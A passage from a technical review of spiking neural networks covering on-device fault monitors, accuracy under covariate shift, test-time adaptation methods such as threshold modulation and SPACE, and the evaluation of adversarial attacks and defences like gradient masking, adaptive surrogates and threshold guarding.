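The method works on all three systems, but the faults it catches differ. Polarity flips, almost undetectable on the first two, are among the easiest to detect on SpikeYOLO. The SpikeYOLO results are also erratic. For temporal jitter, the AUROC falls from 0.96 at the second severity level to 0.67 at the third, even though the damage is worse. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from one system holds for another, and has to damage recordings from the intended camera and test the complete system with them.

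All six faults are also synthetic. A program applied them one at a time to event counts, whereas an overheating camera may develop hot pixels, timing errors and a changed event rate together. Tests with sensors that have failed would be much stronger evidence.

### Fitting the monitor on a small processor

The full detector is too demanding to run on a microcontroller, so Rana and colleagues wrote a reduced version. It reads four channels per layer and only some image positions, and it omits the residual branch. At the highest severity, its average AUROC with 64 frames is 0.831, compared with 0.881 for the full version.

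The loss is much larger for some milder faults. At the second-highest severity of spatial dropout, the AUROC falls from 0.984 to 0.505, so the reduced version performs at about chance level. With so few positions, it probably misses the smaller dead regions.

The monitor has to process each frame within 50 milliseconds, before the next one arrives. On four boards whose processors have hardware for decimal arithmetic, the longest time per frame was 11 to 19 milliseconds, depending on the board. A fifth board, which does this arithmetic in software, took up to 247 milliseconds and could not keep up. The monitor needs about 57 kilobytes of working memory, a small fraction of what the Forward-Forward detector would need to store its examples.

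These times exclude running the spiking network and collecting its membrane potentials. The monitor reads 128 kilobytes of potentials per frame, or about 2.6 megabytes per second. On a neuromorphic chip, these data would have to be sent to a separate processor, or the chip would have to compute the statistics itself. The tests covered neither arrangement and did not measure energy, so it is unknown how much of the spiking network's power savings the monitor would use up.

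## Keeping accuracy when operating conditions change

After an alarm, the operator needs to know how much accuracy the network has lost and how to get it back. Fog, a dirty lens and an ageing sensor change the inputs but not their correct labels (covariate shift), so a robust network should still classify inputs from familiar classes correctly.

### How a changed input spreads through the network

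A modest change in the input can silence a spiking neuron. If haze lowers the example neuron's input by 20%, from 0.6 to 0.48, the neuron stops firing because it needs more than 0.5. A simple conventional unit would pass on a value 20% lower, so the next layer would still receive most of the signal. Strong inputs cause the opposite problem, saturation. The example neuron fires at every step for any input of 1 or more, so its output is the same for inputs of 1 and 2.

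Silent neurons send nothing to the next layer, which can silence more neurons there. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) add in *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* that errors accumulate from layer to layer when slight disturbances switch spikes on or off in neurons near their firing threshold.

Batch normalisation can worsen the loss of accuracy when conditions change. During training, it subtracts the mean from each value and divides the result by the standard deviation, both computed over a group of examples. Developers then freeze the mean and standard deviation for deployment. If these are 0.2 and 0.5, a membrane potential of 0.8 becomes (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 1.2, which is above a threshold of 1. If haze halves all the potentials, 0.8 drops to 0.4, which the frozen values normalise to (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.4, so the neuron does not fire. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation in haze would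 give 0.1 and 0.25, which would restore the result to 1.2.

Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold Modulation for Online Test-Time Adaptation of Spiking Neural Networks*, tested a network on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 common kinds of damage to the CIFAR-10 test photographs at five levels of severity. When the images lost contrast, the distribution of firing rates in the last convolutional layer differed greatly from the distribution on clean images. At the highest severity, the network correctly classified 24% of the low-contrast images, compared with 89% of those with altered brightness.

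### Spiking and conventional networks on the same damaged inputs

Zhang and colleagues made the closest comparison on photographs. They trained networks with matching architectures on clean images only and tested them on damaged ones. Their own "burst" neurons can emit up to four spikes per time step. The table gives averages over all kinds and severities of damage. The 8-bit and 4-bit rows show conventional networks whose outputs can take only 256 or 16 values, respectively.

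| Photographs | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Conventional | 95.8% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Spiking, standard neurons | 95.0% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Spiking, burst neurons | 96.3% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet | Conventional | 69.8% | 34.4% |
| ImageNet | Conventional, 8-bit | 68.1% | 30.1% |
| ImageNet | Conventional, 4-bit | 66.4% | 27.8% |
| ImageNet | Spiking, standard neurons | 63.2% | 24.3% |
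| ImageNet | Spiking, burst neurons | 69.9% | 31.6% |

The differences on CIFAR-10 are small, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so another run might change the order. On ImageNet, the conventional network is clearly ahead. The standard spiking network trails partly because it is less accurate on clean images, but the burst network matches the conventional one on clean images and still scores 2.8 points lower on damaged ones. With the larger ResNet-50 architecture, it scores 8.4 points lower.

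Coarse outputs seem to be part of the cause. Limiting the conventional network to 4 bits lowers its accuracy by 3.3 points on clean images but 6.6 on damaged ones, even though that network has no spikes.

With noisy speech, whether a spiking or a conventional network does better depends on the dataset. Bai, Wang and Yu (2025), in *A Brain-Inspired Gating Mechanism Unlocks Robust Computation in Spiking Neural Networks*, added stray spikes to spoken digits. On the TIDIGITS recordings, a recurrent spiking network with standard neurons scored 73%, against 65% for an LSTM, a conventional network with memory. On SHD, another spoken-digit dataset, the spiking network scored 9% and the LSTM 42%. When they removed spikes instead, the spiking network again did better on TIDIGITS and the LSTM on SHD.

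How well a spiking network tolerates noise also depends on the kind of noise. In *Spiking Neural Networks for Frame-based and Event-based Single Object Localization* (2022), a rate-coded spiking network withstood damage to ordinary images better than its conventional counterpart, but was hurt more by noise from event cameras. A hot pixel keeps sending events to the same neurons, which accumulate them and fire too often. Scattered noise is easier to handle because the effect of an isolated event leaks away before the neuron reaches its threshold. This probably explains why, in *Spike-TBR* (2025), spiking neurons converted noisy event streams into images better than a non-spiking method did.

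How well a spiking network keeps its accuracy can also depend on its spike code. *Latency Coding for Efficient and Low-Latency Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports fewer errors on damaged images with a timing code than with a rate code, both using four time steps. But *Noise-Robust Deep Spiking Neural Networks with Temporal Information* (2021) found that a code with one spike per value withstood deleted spikes best and shifted spikes worst. The choice of code should therefore depend on whether the chip loses spikes or delays them.

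Conventional networks keep their accuracy clearly better than spiking networks on large photographs. For other inputs, neither type is consistently better, so a developer has to test both with the damage expected in use.

### Adjusting thresholds while the network runs

Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled inputs to adjust a trained network during use. The usual methods for conventional networks update the normalisation or the weights. On many neuromorphic chips neither is possible, because developers merge the normalisation into the weights before loading the network, and the weights then stay fixed.

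Zhao and colleagues move each neuron's threshold instead. They train the network with normalised membrane potentials and then convert the normalisation into an equivalent threshold. With θ for the original threshold, μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the potentials, and γ and β for a scale and a shift learned in training:

new threshold = (θ − β) · σ / γ + μ

With θ and γ at 1 and β at 0, the clean potentials in the example give a threshold of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. In haze, the threshold drops to 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. The neuron's potential also halves, from 0.8 to 0.4, so it stays above the threshold and the neuron fires in both cases. The method needs no labels or gradients.

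At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, adaptation raised one network's average accuracy from 53.3% to 74.8%. Accuracy on low-contrast images rose from 24% to 81%. Adaptation slightly reduced accuracy on images with brightness changes or JPEG compression, the two kinds of damage that had affected the network least.

These figures come from batches of 64 images, which give good estimates of the mean and standard deviation, but a small device may receive one image at a time. For another network, whose training included artificially altered images, average accuracy rose from 68.0% to 79.8% with batches of 64 and to 76.1% with single images.

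The formula cannot distinguish haze from a change in subject matter. If an event camera is pointed at an empty sky for an hour, low activity is normal. The method would lower the thresholds anyway, and background noise might then trigger spikes. An operator should test for this with long, uneventful recordings.

### How SPACE adapts to a single input

*SPACE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the network to each test input separately, without labels, training data or other test inputs. Its four-step method is based on the idea that small alterations to an image should not change where the network's features appear in it.

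1. Make 32 altered copies of the input (64 for ImageNet), for example by shifting or recolouring it slightly.
2. Run the copies through the network and count each neuron's spikes in one of the last layers before the classifier. These neurons form channels, and each channel responds to one feature at different positions.
3. Compare the copies channel by channel, and change the weights by one gradient step that makes their spike counts more alike.
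4. Run the original input through the changed network and output that answer.

For the comparison, a softmax turns each channel's spike counts into shares p that add up to 1 over all positions. The similarity of copies i and j is the following sum, averaged over the channels:

similarity = sum over positions of p(i) · p(j)

Suppose a channel has two positions. If each copy produces counts of 3 and 1, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12, and the similarity is 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79. If the second copy instead produces counts of 1 and 3, the similarity is only 0.21. Two copies that each produce counts of 2 and 2 agree perfectly but score only 0.5. The method therefore rewards concentrated activity as well as agreement, so a network could in principle raise the score by firing in the same place for every input.

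Luo and colleagues apply the gradient step to the model's parameters without limiting it to particular layers. However, the classifier comes after the compared layer and cannot affect the similarity, so in effect only the weights up to that layer change.

The table compares accuracy without adaptation, with SPACE, and with MEMO, a method for conventional networks that makes the final answers for the copies agree. Datasets whose names end in C contain damaged inputs, here at the highest severity.

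| Test data | Spiking network | No adaptation | MEMO | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | VGG9 | 66.6% | 69.2% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet11 | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | VGG11 | 40.6% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | VGG11 | 14.5% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | Transformer | 67.6% | 67.6% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons) | Transformer | 41.9% | 42.2% | 45.1% |
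| ImageNet-A (deceptive photographs) | Transformer | 15.1% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| DVS Gesture-C (event camera) | ConvLSTM | 59.9% | 60.2% | 65.9% |

For CIFAR-100-C, the table uses the mean of the 15 published results, 41.85%, because the published average of 41.58% does not match them.

SPACE improves accuracy on every dataset compared with no adaptation, but mostly by one to four points. The largest gain is on DVS Gesture-C, which *Scalable Dendritic Modeling Advances Expressive and Robust Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) introduced as a damaged version of the gesture recordings. Accuracy there rose from 37% to 52% when pixels had to pause after each event, and from 31% to 43% when event times were wrong. It hardly changed for displaced events or added noise, where accuracy was already 92%.

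Accuracy on low-contrast images in CIFAR-10-C rose only from 22.5% to 23.9%. Threshold adjustment achieved far more on this kind of damage, although the networks and batch sizes differ. A likely reason for the small gain is that agreement between copies doesn't help if the neurons are silent in all of them. Luo and colleagues also describe a simple surrogate gradient that is zero below the threshold, so a silent neuron would receive no correction from it.

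They also tested SITA, which adjusts normalisation using altered copies of one image, but it didn't help. They conclude that such adjustments hardly change spiking patterns. Zhao and colleagues' results contradict this as a general rule, since updating a spiking network's normalisation with batches of 64 images halved its errors.

The published gains may also be somewhat higher than an operator would get in practice, because Luo and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.001 to 0.8 and chose the one that performed best. An operator without labels for the new data cannot choose the rate this way.

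### What adaptation costs on a small device

On graphics processors, SPACE increased the time per image from 0.144 to 0.345 seconds. These processors handle many copies in parallel, so two copies took almost as long as 32. A device that processes one copy at a time would need 32 runs of 25 time steps plus a final run for the answer, or 825 steps instead of 25. Calculating the gradient adds further computation and requires storing the neurons' states at every step.

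Using fewer copies is risky. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 69.8% with eight copies to 54.6% with two, which is twelve points below the network without adaptation.

Many neuromorphic chips cannot calculate gradients through a deep network. Researchers have demonstrated backpropagation, the standard way to calculate them, on spiking hardware, but Luo and colleagues concede that SPACE may be unusable where resources are scarce because it relies on backpropagation. Some chips, such as Loihi, support local learning rules that change a connection based on the activity of the two neurons it joins. According to Zhao and colleagues, nobody had developed on-chip learning for test-time adaptation as of 2025.

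Threshold adjustment uses much less energy. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it raises the energy per image from 168 to 173 microjoules. Adding a gradient step that makes the network's answers more confident increased accuracy from 68.6% to 69.1% in one of their tests, but raised energy from 181 to 1,317 microjoules. These energy figures are estimated from operation counts, and a real chip may lack efficient circuits for computing means and standard deviations.

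### Does spike-timing plasticity help with drift?

Local learning rules would avoid the need for gradients. *Brain-inspired spike-timing plasticity for reliable label-efficient event-camera vision* (Sadoun, Sharif and Banad, 2026) describes a drone detector that uses one based on spike timing. The rule trains a small spiking network to select one of six ways to process a recording, based on 17 statistics such as event activity. Conventional algorithms then find the drones.

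To imitate drift, the researchers split 184 recordings chronologically. They used the first 113 to set up the system and presented the other 71 one at a time, checking detection on 30 held-out recordings after each. They compared the gate with streaming k-means, which sorts recordings into groups and moves the group centres as new recordings arrive. The gate's mean average precision was higher than that of streaming k-means in all 20 random starts, by an average of 2.03 points with a standard deviation of 0.58.

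This result could mean that the gate is better under any conditions, rather than that it copes better with drift. Sadoun and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a random split that mixed early and late recordings. The advantage disappeared. The gate scored 0.44 points lower on average, with a standard deviation of 1.97, and was ahead in only 6 of 20 runs. The average is precise enough to rule out a general advantage of two points. Without this control, a buyer might pay for the gate where conditions never change and get no benefit.

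The control shows when the gate helps but not why. In the version that gained 2.03 points, the gate's plastic weights stay frozen during use. The table gives results for 19 matching random starts.

| Gate | Advantage over streaming k-means |
|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 1.86 ± 0.96 points |
| Random weights, learning during use | 1.93 ± 0.64 points |
| Trained weights, frozen | 2.04 ± 0.60 points |
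| Trained weights, learning during use | 1.92 ± 0.63 points |

An untrained gate achieves nearly the whole gain, and letting a trained gate keep learning during use adds nothing. Versions without spikes gained almost nothing, so the benefit seems to come from converting the statistics into spikes through random connections. Training mainly makes the result more predictable, reducing the standard deviation of the gate's precision between random starts from 0.61 to 0.09 points.

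The 20 runs show that the result does not depend on a lucky start, but they all used the same drift, so it may not hold for other kinds. The study is good evidence for a spiking gate under one gradual change, but it does not provide any evidence that plasticity during use protects a network.

### Predictive coding on graph data

*Spiking Graph Predictive Coding for Reliable OOD Generalization* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGHT, a method for graphs, which consist of items and the links between them. In a citation graph, for example, the items are papers, and the network predicts each paper's topic from its words and the papers linked to it. SIGHT can be added to a conventional graph network.

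SIGHT turns each item's features into random spikes over 25 time steps. Each layer first computes a prediction P from the linked items. It then corrects its state Z in 20 rounds, using the difference between the two:

error = P − Z

new Z = spikes of (P + γ · spikes of the error)

The factor γ sets the strength of the correction. A large remaining error means that the layer's information still conflicts, and on the citation graphs, larger errors were associated with lower confidence. Training uses local updates instead of backpropagation.

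Ren and colleagues tested two kinds of shift. For covariate shift, they added misleading artificial features but kept the topics the same. In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. The table compares a conventional graph network, GCN, with and without SIGHT on shifted data.

| Data | Shift | Accuracy, GCN | Accuracy, SIGHT | Calibration error, GCN | Calibration error, SIGHT |
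|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Covariate | 43.5% | 95.6% | 0.391 | 0.009 |
| Citeseer | Covariate | 46.6% | 91.2% | 0.334 | 0.024 |
| Pubmed | Covariate | 73.7% | 90.1% | 0.146 | 0.006 |
| Twitch | Concept | 57.5% | 60.6% | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| CBAS | Concept | 69.6% | 76.4% | 0.116 | 0.086 |

SIGHT scores higher under covariate shift than on unshifted data for all three citation graphs. On Citeseer, it scores 91.2% with the shift and 86.6% without. A shift that makes the task easier is a poor model of fog or a worn sensor, and the artificial features may even contain information about the topics.

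Ren and colleagues ran ablations that removed one part of SIGHT at a time. On shifted Cora data, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 68.4% without spikes, but only to 95.2% without predictive coding. The calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.146 without spikes and to 0.020 without predictive coding. Predictive coding therefore improves calibration on Cora, while accuracy depends mostly on the spiking part. That part also rescales every feature to between 0 and 1, which could remove some of the artificial shift before the first spike. The ablations did not test rescaling alone.

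The results under concept shift are less encouraging. Adding SIGHT to GAT, another conventional graph network, lowered accuracy on CBAS from 70.4% to 59.9%. CBAS has only 700 items, so its results are less certain, but a developer cannot assume that SIGHT can be added to any network without lowering accuracy.

### Preparing the network during training

Training for difficult conditions in advance avoids changing the network during use. Bai and colleagues do this with a gated neuron, in which incoming spikes also speed up the leak. If the input D stays constant and the neuron does not fire, its potential settles at:

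potential = W · D / (g + C · D)

W is the usual connection weight, g is the fixed leak, and C is a second learned weight that controls the extra leak. With all three at 1, doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the potential from 0.50 to 0.67. Without the extra leak, the potential would double from 1 to 2. The gate therefore dampens bursts of stray input.

The networks were trained on clean speech only and then tested with added noise. On TIDIGITS with stray spikes, a network without recurrent connections scored 95% with gated neurons and 47% with standard ones. On SHD, gating raised the recurrent network's accuracy from 9% to 79%, compared with 42% for the LSTM. When the noise removed spikes from SHD, however, the gated network scored 62% and the LSTM 65%. This fits the mechanism, since a faster leak cannot replace missing input. Gating also requires a second weight for each connection, and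 a chip with a built-in neuron model may not support gated neurons.

Burst neurons make the change between silence and firing less abrupt because they can send several spikes instead of just one. If a disturbance reduces the count from three spikes to two, the next layer still receives most of the signal. Zhang and colleagues also penalize large weights because these would amplify disturbances. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, allowing bursts raised accuracy from 84.8% to 86.0%. The estimated energy per image was 1.82 millijoules with bursts, compared with 0.67 for standard spiking neurons and 7.98 for the conventional network.

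Random firing during training can also help. In *Exploiting Noise as a Resource for Computation and Learning* (2023), networks with noisy neurons usually kept more accuracy when event data was missing. Another option is to take a conventional network that has already learned to resist altered images and convert it into a spiking network. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023), this gave 83.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, about two points more than an earlier method for training robust spiking networks.

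The simplest remedy is to train the network on data that contains the kind of damage expected in use, and it works for any kind of network. In the *Spike-TBR* experiments, this helped a non-spiking model when the training noise was as strong as the test noise. Developers should try it before they adopt a new type of neuron.

### When to adapt, retrain or stop

Adaptation without labels can reinforce mistakes. A common method, entropy minimisation, makes the network more confident in whatever it predicts. If it predicts "no drone" with 60% confidence while a drone is in view, the update pushes that confidence towards 100%. The next update relies on the updated network's predictions, so the error can grow. In the worst case, the network minimises entropy by giving the same answer to every input with full confidence.

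Adaptation can also reduce accuracy without entropy minimisation. Zhao and colleagues trained a network on photographs of house numbers and adapted its thresholds to other digits. Its error rate fell from 53% to 30% on MNIST but rose from 26% to 30% on USPS, a set of scanned postal digits. On USPS the error rate dropped during the first batches and then climbed, so a short trial would have wrongly suggested that adaptation helped.

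Adapting makes sense for a covariate shift that is likely to pass. Threshold adjustment is the first method to try, because it takes little computation and is easy to undo. The device should keep the original settings and return to them when conditions improve. Methods that adapt to each input separately limit the damage further if they restart from the original weights every time, because a bad update then affects only one answer.

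Retraining is better for lasting changes, such as a new camera or a new season, when someone can collect labelled examples. It is the only option under pure concept shift, where the inputs look the same but their correct labels have changed, because no method can detect or correct for that change without labelled data.

The system should stop answering when the input no longer contains the necessary information, or when adaptation leaves accuracy too low for the task. On low-contrast CIFAR-100-C images, for example, SPACE raised accuracy from 5.4% to 5.7%, which is still too low to be useful. A person must then clean a blocked lens or examine an object from an unknown class.

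A small labelled sample from the new conditions is the best guide to this decision. With 100 examples and an accuracy of about 70%, the margin of error is 9 percentage points, so the sample can reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a two-point gain.

Every lasting change to the network also invalidates earlier checks. Calibration temperatures, conformal cut-offs and the normal ranges of a monitor like that of Rana and colleagues were all measured on the network before the change, so the developer has to measure them again. If the network keeps adapting, the developer has to repeat these checks, which can take more work than the adaptation itself.

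## Testing against deliberately altered inputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. Unlike fog or an ageing sensor, an attacker searches for the change that does the most harm. In most tests, the attacker knows the network's weights and may change each colour value of an image by at most 8 of 255 levels (about 3%), which a person would hardly notice.

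The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates the slope of the network's error for every input value and takes one step uphill:

altered value = original value + ε · sign(slope)

Here ε is the largest permitted change. With ε at 0.03, a pixel of brightness 0.50 becomes 0.53 if the slope is positive and 0.47 if it is negative. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the slope after each one and pulls back any value that has moved by more than ε. Auto-PGD also adjusts its step size as it goes.

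### The claim of natural robustness

Many researchers hold that spiking networks naturally resist deliberately altered inputs. In *MPD-SGR*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these networks inherently more robust than conventional ones and therefore well suited to high-security uses such as autonomous driving. The claim goes back to experiments from around 2019 to 2021, in which researchers attributed the robustness mainly to the random coding of inputs and the leak in the neurons.

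Under a random rate code, raising a pixel's brightness by 3% of the full range raises its chance of spiking at each time step by only 3 percentage points. Over four steps, its spikes stay the same about 88% of the time. But a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who shifts all of them still changes nearly 400 spikes and chooses whether each one is added or removed.

The leak helps against scattered noise, but an attacker can target neurons that are close to changing their behaviour. The example neuron with a decay of 0.5 first fires at step 3 for constant inputs between about 0.571 and 0.667. Delaying that spike requires lowering the input by 0.03 if it is 0.6, but by only 0.004 if it is 0.575.

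Luu and Luu (2025), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, claim that spiking networks can be robust without any defence. Their undefended SEW-ResNet50, a spiking network with shortcuts between layers, was 40.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 under a seven-step PGD attack, compared with 22.7% for a spiking network with a published defence. On clean images, though, the undefended network was only 73.3% accurate, compared with 92.7% for the defended one.

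Luu and Luu explain the result by sparse gradients, meaning that the slope is zero for many values inside the network. One cause is max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small patch. When they replaced it with averaging, accuracy under attack fell to 33.3% and accuracy on unaltered images rose to 75.3%. This confirms that zero slopes hinder the attack, but it doesn't show whether the network can withstand altered images or the attack merely failed to find the alterations that would fool it. Luu and Luu concede that misleading gradients may have influenced their results.

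### How a poor surrogate makes a weak network look strong

The main objection to the claim is that the tests may have been too weak. With a poor surrogate gradient, an attack changes the pixels in the wrong directions and fails. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, measured how much the choice of surrogate matters. They ran Auto-PGD with seven surrogates against the same trained networks, changing only the slope calculation. On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled an undefended spiking network on 17.4% of the images with the least successful surrogate and 94.6% with the most successful. A tester who used only the least successful one would have reported that the network was highly robust. With the best surrogate, the attack also fooled a SEW-ResNet18 on 93% of the images. That network is a smaller relative of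 the one Luu and Luu found robust, although the two teams trained their networks and presented inputs to them differently.

No single surrogate works best on every network. A curve made of two exponentials was among the worst on that CIFAR-10 network but the best on two ImageNet networks. The surrogate used in training is not always the best choice either. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that a single-step attack on one CIFAR-10 network succeeded 52.4% of the time with the training surrogate, and 79.6% of the time with a curve whose width followed the spread of the membrane potentials.

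In their tests on a spiking transformer on ImageNet, an older attack method fooled the network on 5.0% of images with one step, but on only 2.8% with PGD, which takes multiple steps. More steps should make an attack stronger, so a drop like this suggests that the slopes are wrong. With the potential-dependent curve, PGD fooled the same network on every image.

### Fitting the surrogate to each neuron

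*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, gives the most thorough answer so far. The paper starts from a trade-off in how wide to make the surrogate curve. A narrow curve closely resembles the true firing rule but gives almost no slope to any neuron that isn't near its threshold, while a wide curve gives every neuron an inaccurate slope.

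To measure how far the slope has vanished, they take the area under the curve up to the neuron's distance d from the threshold, on both sides. The whole area is 1, so the measure runs from 0 (no vanishing) to 1 (complete vanishing). For a common curve based on the arctangent, with α for its sharpness:

vanishing = (2/π) · arctan(π · α · d / 2)

With a sharpness of 2, a neuron 0.1 from its threshold scores 0.19 and one 0.5 away scores 0.64. With a sharpness of 20, they score 0.80 and 0.96, so both contribute little to the attack. Under the true firing rule, a neuron at any distance above zero scores 1.

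The method gives each neuron its own sharpness at every time step, instead of using one for the whole network. During the attack on an image, it tracks the neuron's average distance from the threshold and divides a constant by that average to get the sharpness. For a target score of 0.87 the constant is about 3.1, so a neuron that stays around 0.1 from its threshold gets a sharpness of about 31, and one around 0.5 away gets about 6. The full formula widens the curves slightly when the distances vary a lot.

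Wang, Zhao and colleagues also changed PGD's step rule. Their version takes earlier gradients into account, sets a separate step size for each pixel and limits the size of every step, which makes it less sensitive to errors that remain in the gradients.

The tester always runs the altered image through the real network, whose forward calculation doesn't use the surrogate. A poor surrogate can therefore make the tester miss adversarial examples, but not report false ones. If two attacks have the same limit on how much they can change the image, the one with the higher success rate gives the better estimate of the network's vulnerability.

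Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with the standard surrogate had a success rate of 75.4%. The adaptive surrogate raised it to 84.1%, and the new step rule raised it to 88.4%. The difference was largest for a network of parallel spiking neurons, which process all time steps at once and never reset. On that network, the weakest method reached 43.4% and the adaptive one 98.6%. Comparing against the weakest method slightly overstates the improvement, since the standard surrogate already reached 78.6%.

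### From success rate to accuracy

An operator needs to know how often the network is still right under attack, and a success rate of 88.4% doesn't say so until one knows what it counts. If testers attack only images that the network first got right, the conversion is:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy · (1 − success rate)

The adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 78.7%. If the 88.4% attack success rate covers only the images the network had classified correctly, its accuracy under attack is 78.7% · 0.116, or 9.1%. If the rate covers all images, including those the network got wrong anyway, the accuracy is 100% − 88.4%, or 11.6%. Wang, Zhao and colleagues do not specify which, so the accuracy is 9 to 12%. With the standard surrogate, the same network seemed to keep an accuracy of 19 to 25%. The parallel-neuron network seemed to keep 44 to 57% under the weakest attack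 but actually keeps little more than 1%.

Readers can sometimes infer from the reported numbers which images a success rate covers. Lun and colleagues report an attack success rate of 4.1% against a network that misclassifies 9.35% of clean images. A rate over all images could not be that low, so theirs must cover only images that the network classified correctly.

The stronger attack also provides a new test of the two early explanations for natural robustness. Measured again only on images classified correctly before the attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7.4% for a network without a leak and 14.0% for one with a leak. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 4.3% and 5.3%. The leak may help a little, but not enough to rely on.

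Random input coding looks better. Under the most successful attack, a network with a random rate code kept 26% accuracy, compared with 9% for one that received the raw pixel values, although the random-code network was 7 points less accurate on unaltered inputs. Some of the advantage under attack may again come from a weaker test. When spikes are random, the attacker has to average the slope over several runs, and this attack used ten runs per step but only 50 steps instead of 100.

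### Defences that have faced the stronger attack

Adversarial training is the best-established defence. In each round of training, developers alter images to make the network misclassify them, then train it on those images with the correct labels. TRADES, a variant, also penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and altered versions of an image, which lets developers balance accuracy against robustness.

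Regularisation adds a penalty to the training error for properties that help an attacker. One method, RAT, combines adversarial training with limits on how much each layer can amplify a change. Another penalises large or widespread input gradients to make them sparse. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks that Wang, Zhao and colleagues attacked in 100 steps. Each range covers both ways of counting.

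| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under attack, standard surrogate | Under attack, adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.7% | 19–25% | 9–12% |
| RAT | 80.0% | 23–29% | 11–14% |
| TRADES | 81.1% | 27–34% | 17–20% |
| Adversarial training with sparse gradients | 77.9% | 31–39% | 18–23% |

All four still beat an undefended network, but each loses at least a third of the accuracy it seemed to keep, and the worst loses half or more. The remaining accuracy is an upper limit, because attack success rates were still rising slowly after 1,000 steps, and a different setting for the width of the curves raised the rate against the first network from 88.4% to 89.3%.

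The same problem probably weakens the defences. Adversarial training for spiking networks usually generates its altered images with five to ten steps of PGD and the standard surrogate gradient. These attacks are weak, so training on them is unlikely to make a network robust to stronger ones.

Xu and colleagues tested four other kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with the best of several surrogates. Two of them, HIRE and TIC, were designed for spiking networks. HIRE seemed strong against the worst surrogate, which fooled it on 31.3% of the images, but the best surrogate fooled it on 98.5%. TIC failed on all images. The two methods borrowed from conventional networks did better. Training with mild adversarial examples left an accuracy of about 20%, and TRADES with millions of generated extra images left about 29%. However, these two methods were less accurate on unaltered images, at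 73.2% and 66.8% respectively, compared with 89.0% for HIRE and 92.3% for TIC.

### Keeping neurons away from the threshold

Several newer defences try to make spikes harder to flip. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, a paper from the ICLR conference, penalise membrane potentials close to the threshold. With θ for the threshold and m for the width of the zone to keep clear:

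penalty = max(0, m − |potential − θ|)

With a threshold of 1 and a zone of 0.5, the penalty is 0.4 for a potential of 0.9 and zero for a potential of 0.3. The weight of the penalty grows during training because a strong penalty at the start would keep the network from learning. The penalty reduced the number of neurons near the threshold by about 40%.

One defence adds random noise to the potential of neurons that remain close to the firing threshold, which makes firing probabilistic. Suppose the threshold is 1 and an attacker raises a neuron's potential from 0.95 to 1.01. Without noise, this change makes the neuron fire. With noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2, it only raises the chance of firing from 40% to 52%.

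The combination, called threshold guarding, gave large gains on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under PGD with different numbers of steps.

| Training | Clean | 7 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 91.3% | 21.2% | 17.5% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| The same with threshold guarding | 88.2% | 42.5% | 35.0% | 24.8% | 20.1% |
| RAT | 91.4% | 23.9% | 19.8% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
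| The same with threshold guarding | 87.3% | 54.6% | 47.7% | 38.1% | 33.1% |

The gain over plain adversarial training shrinks from 21 points at 7 steps to 7 points at 40, and the guarded network's accuracy is still falling when the test ends. So part of the defence only slows the attack. On CIFAR-100 with a smaller network, threshold guarding was slightly less accurate than plain adversarial training at 40 steps (6.6% against 7.5%).

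An experiment that tested the penalty and the noise separately, on CIFAR-100 with RAT, supports the same conclusion. The penalty alone raised accuracy against the one-step attack from 20.9% to 26.2%, but lowered it from 6.9% to 6.2% against 40 steps of PGD and reduced clean accuracy by 6.4 points. Against 40 steps, accuracy was 9.1% with noise alone and 9.3% with both. The noise therefore accounted for most of the gain, at least against the strongest attack in that comparison.

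Noise can also obstruct the test, because the gradient changes from run to run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues averaged over three runs in a separate experiment with Auto-PGD. Threshold guarding with adversarial training then kept 7.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after 40 steps, compared with 7.2% for sparse gradients with adversarial training. Its lead had been 4.5 points at 7 steps.

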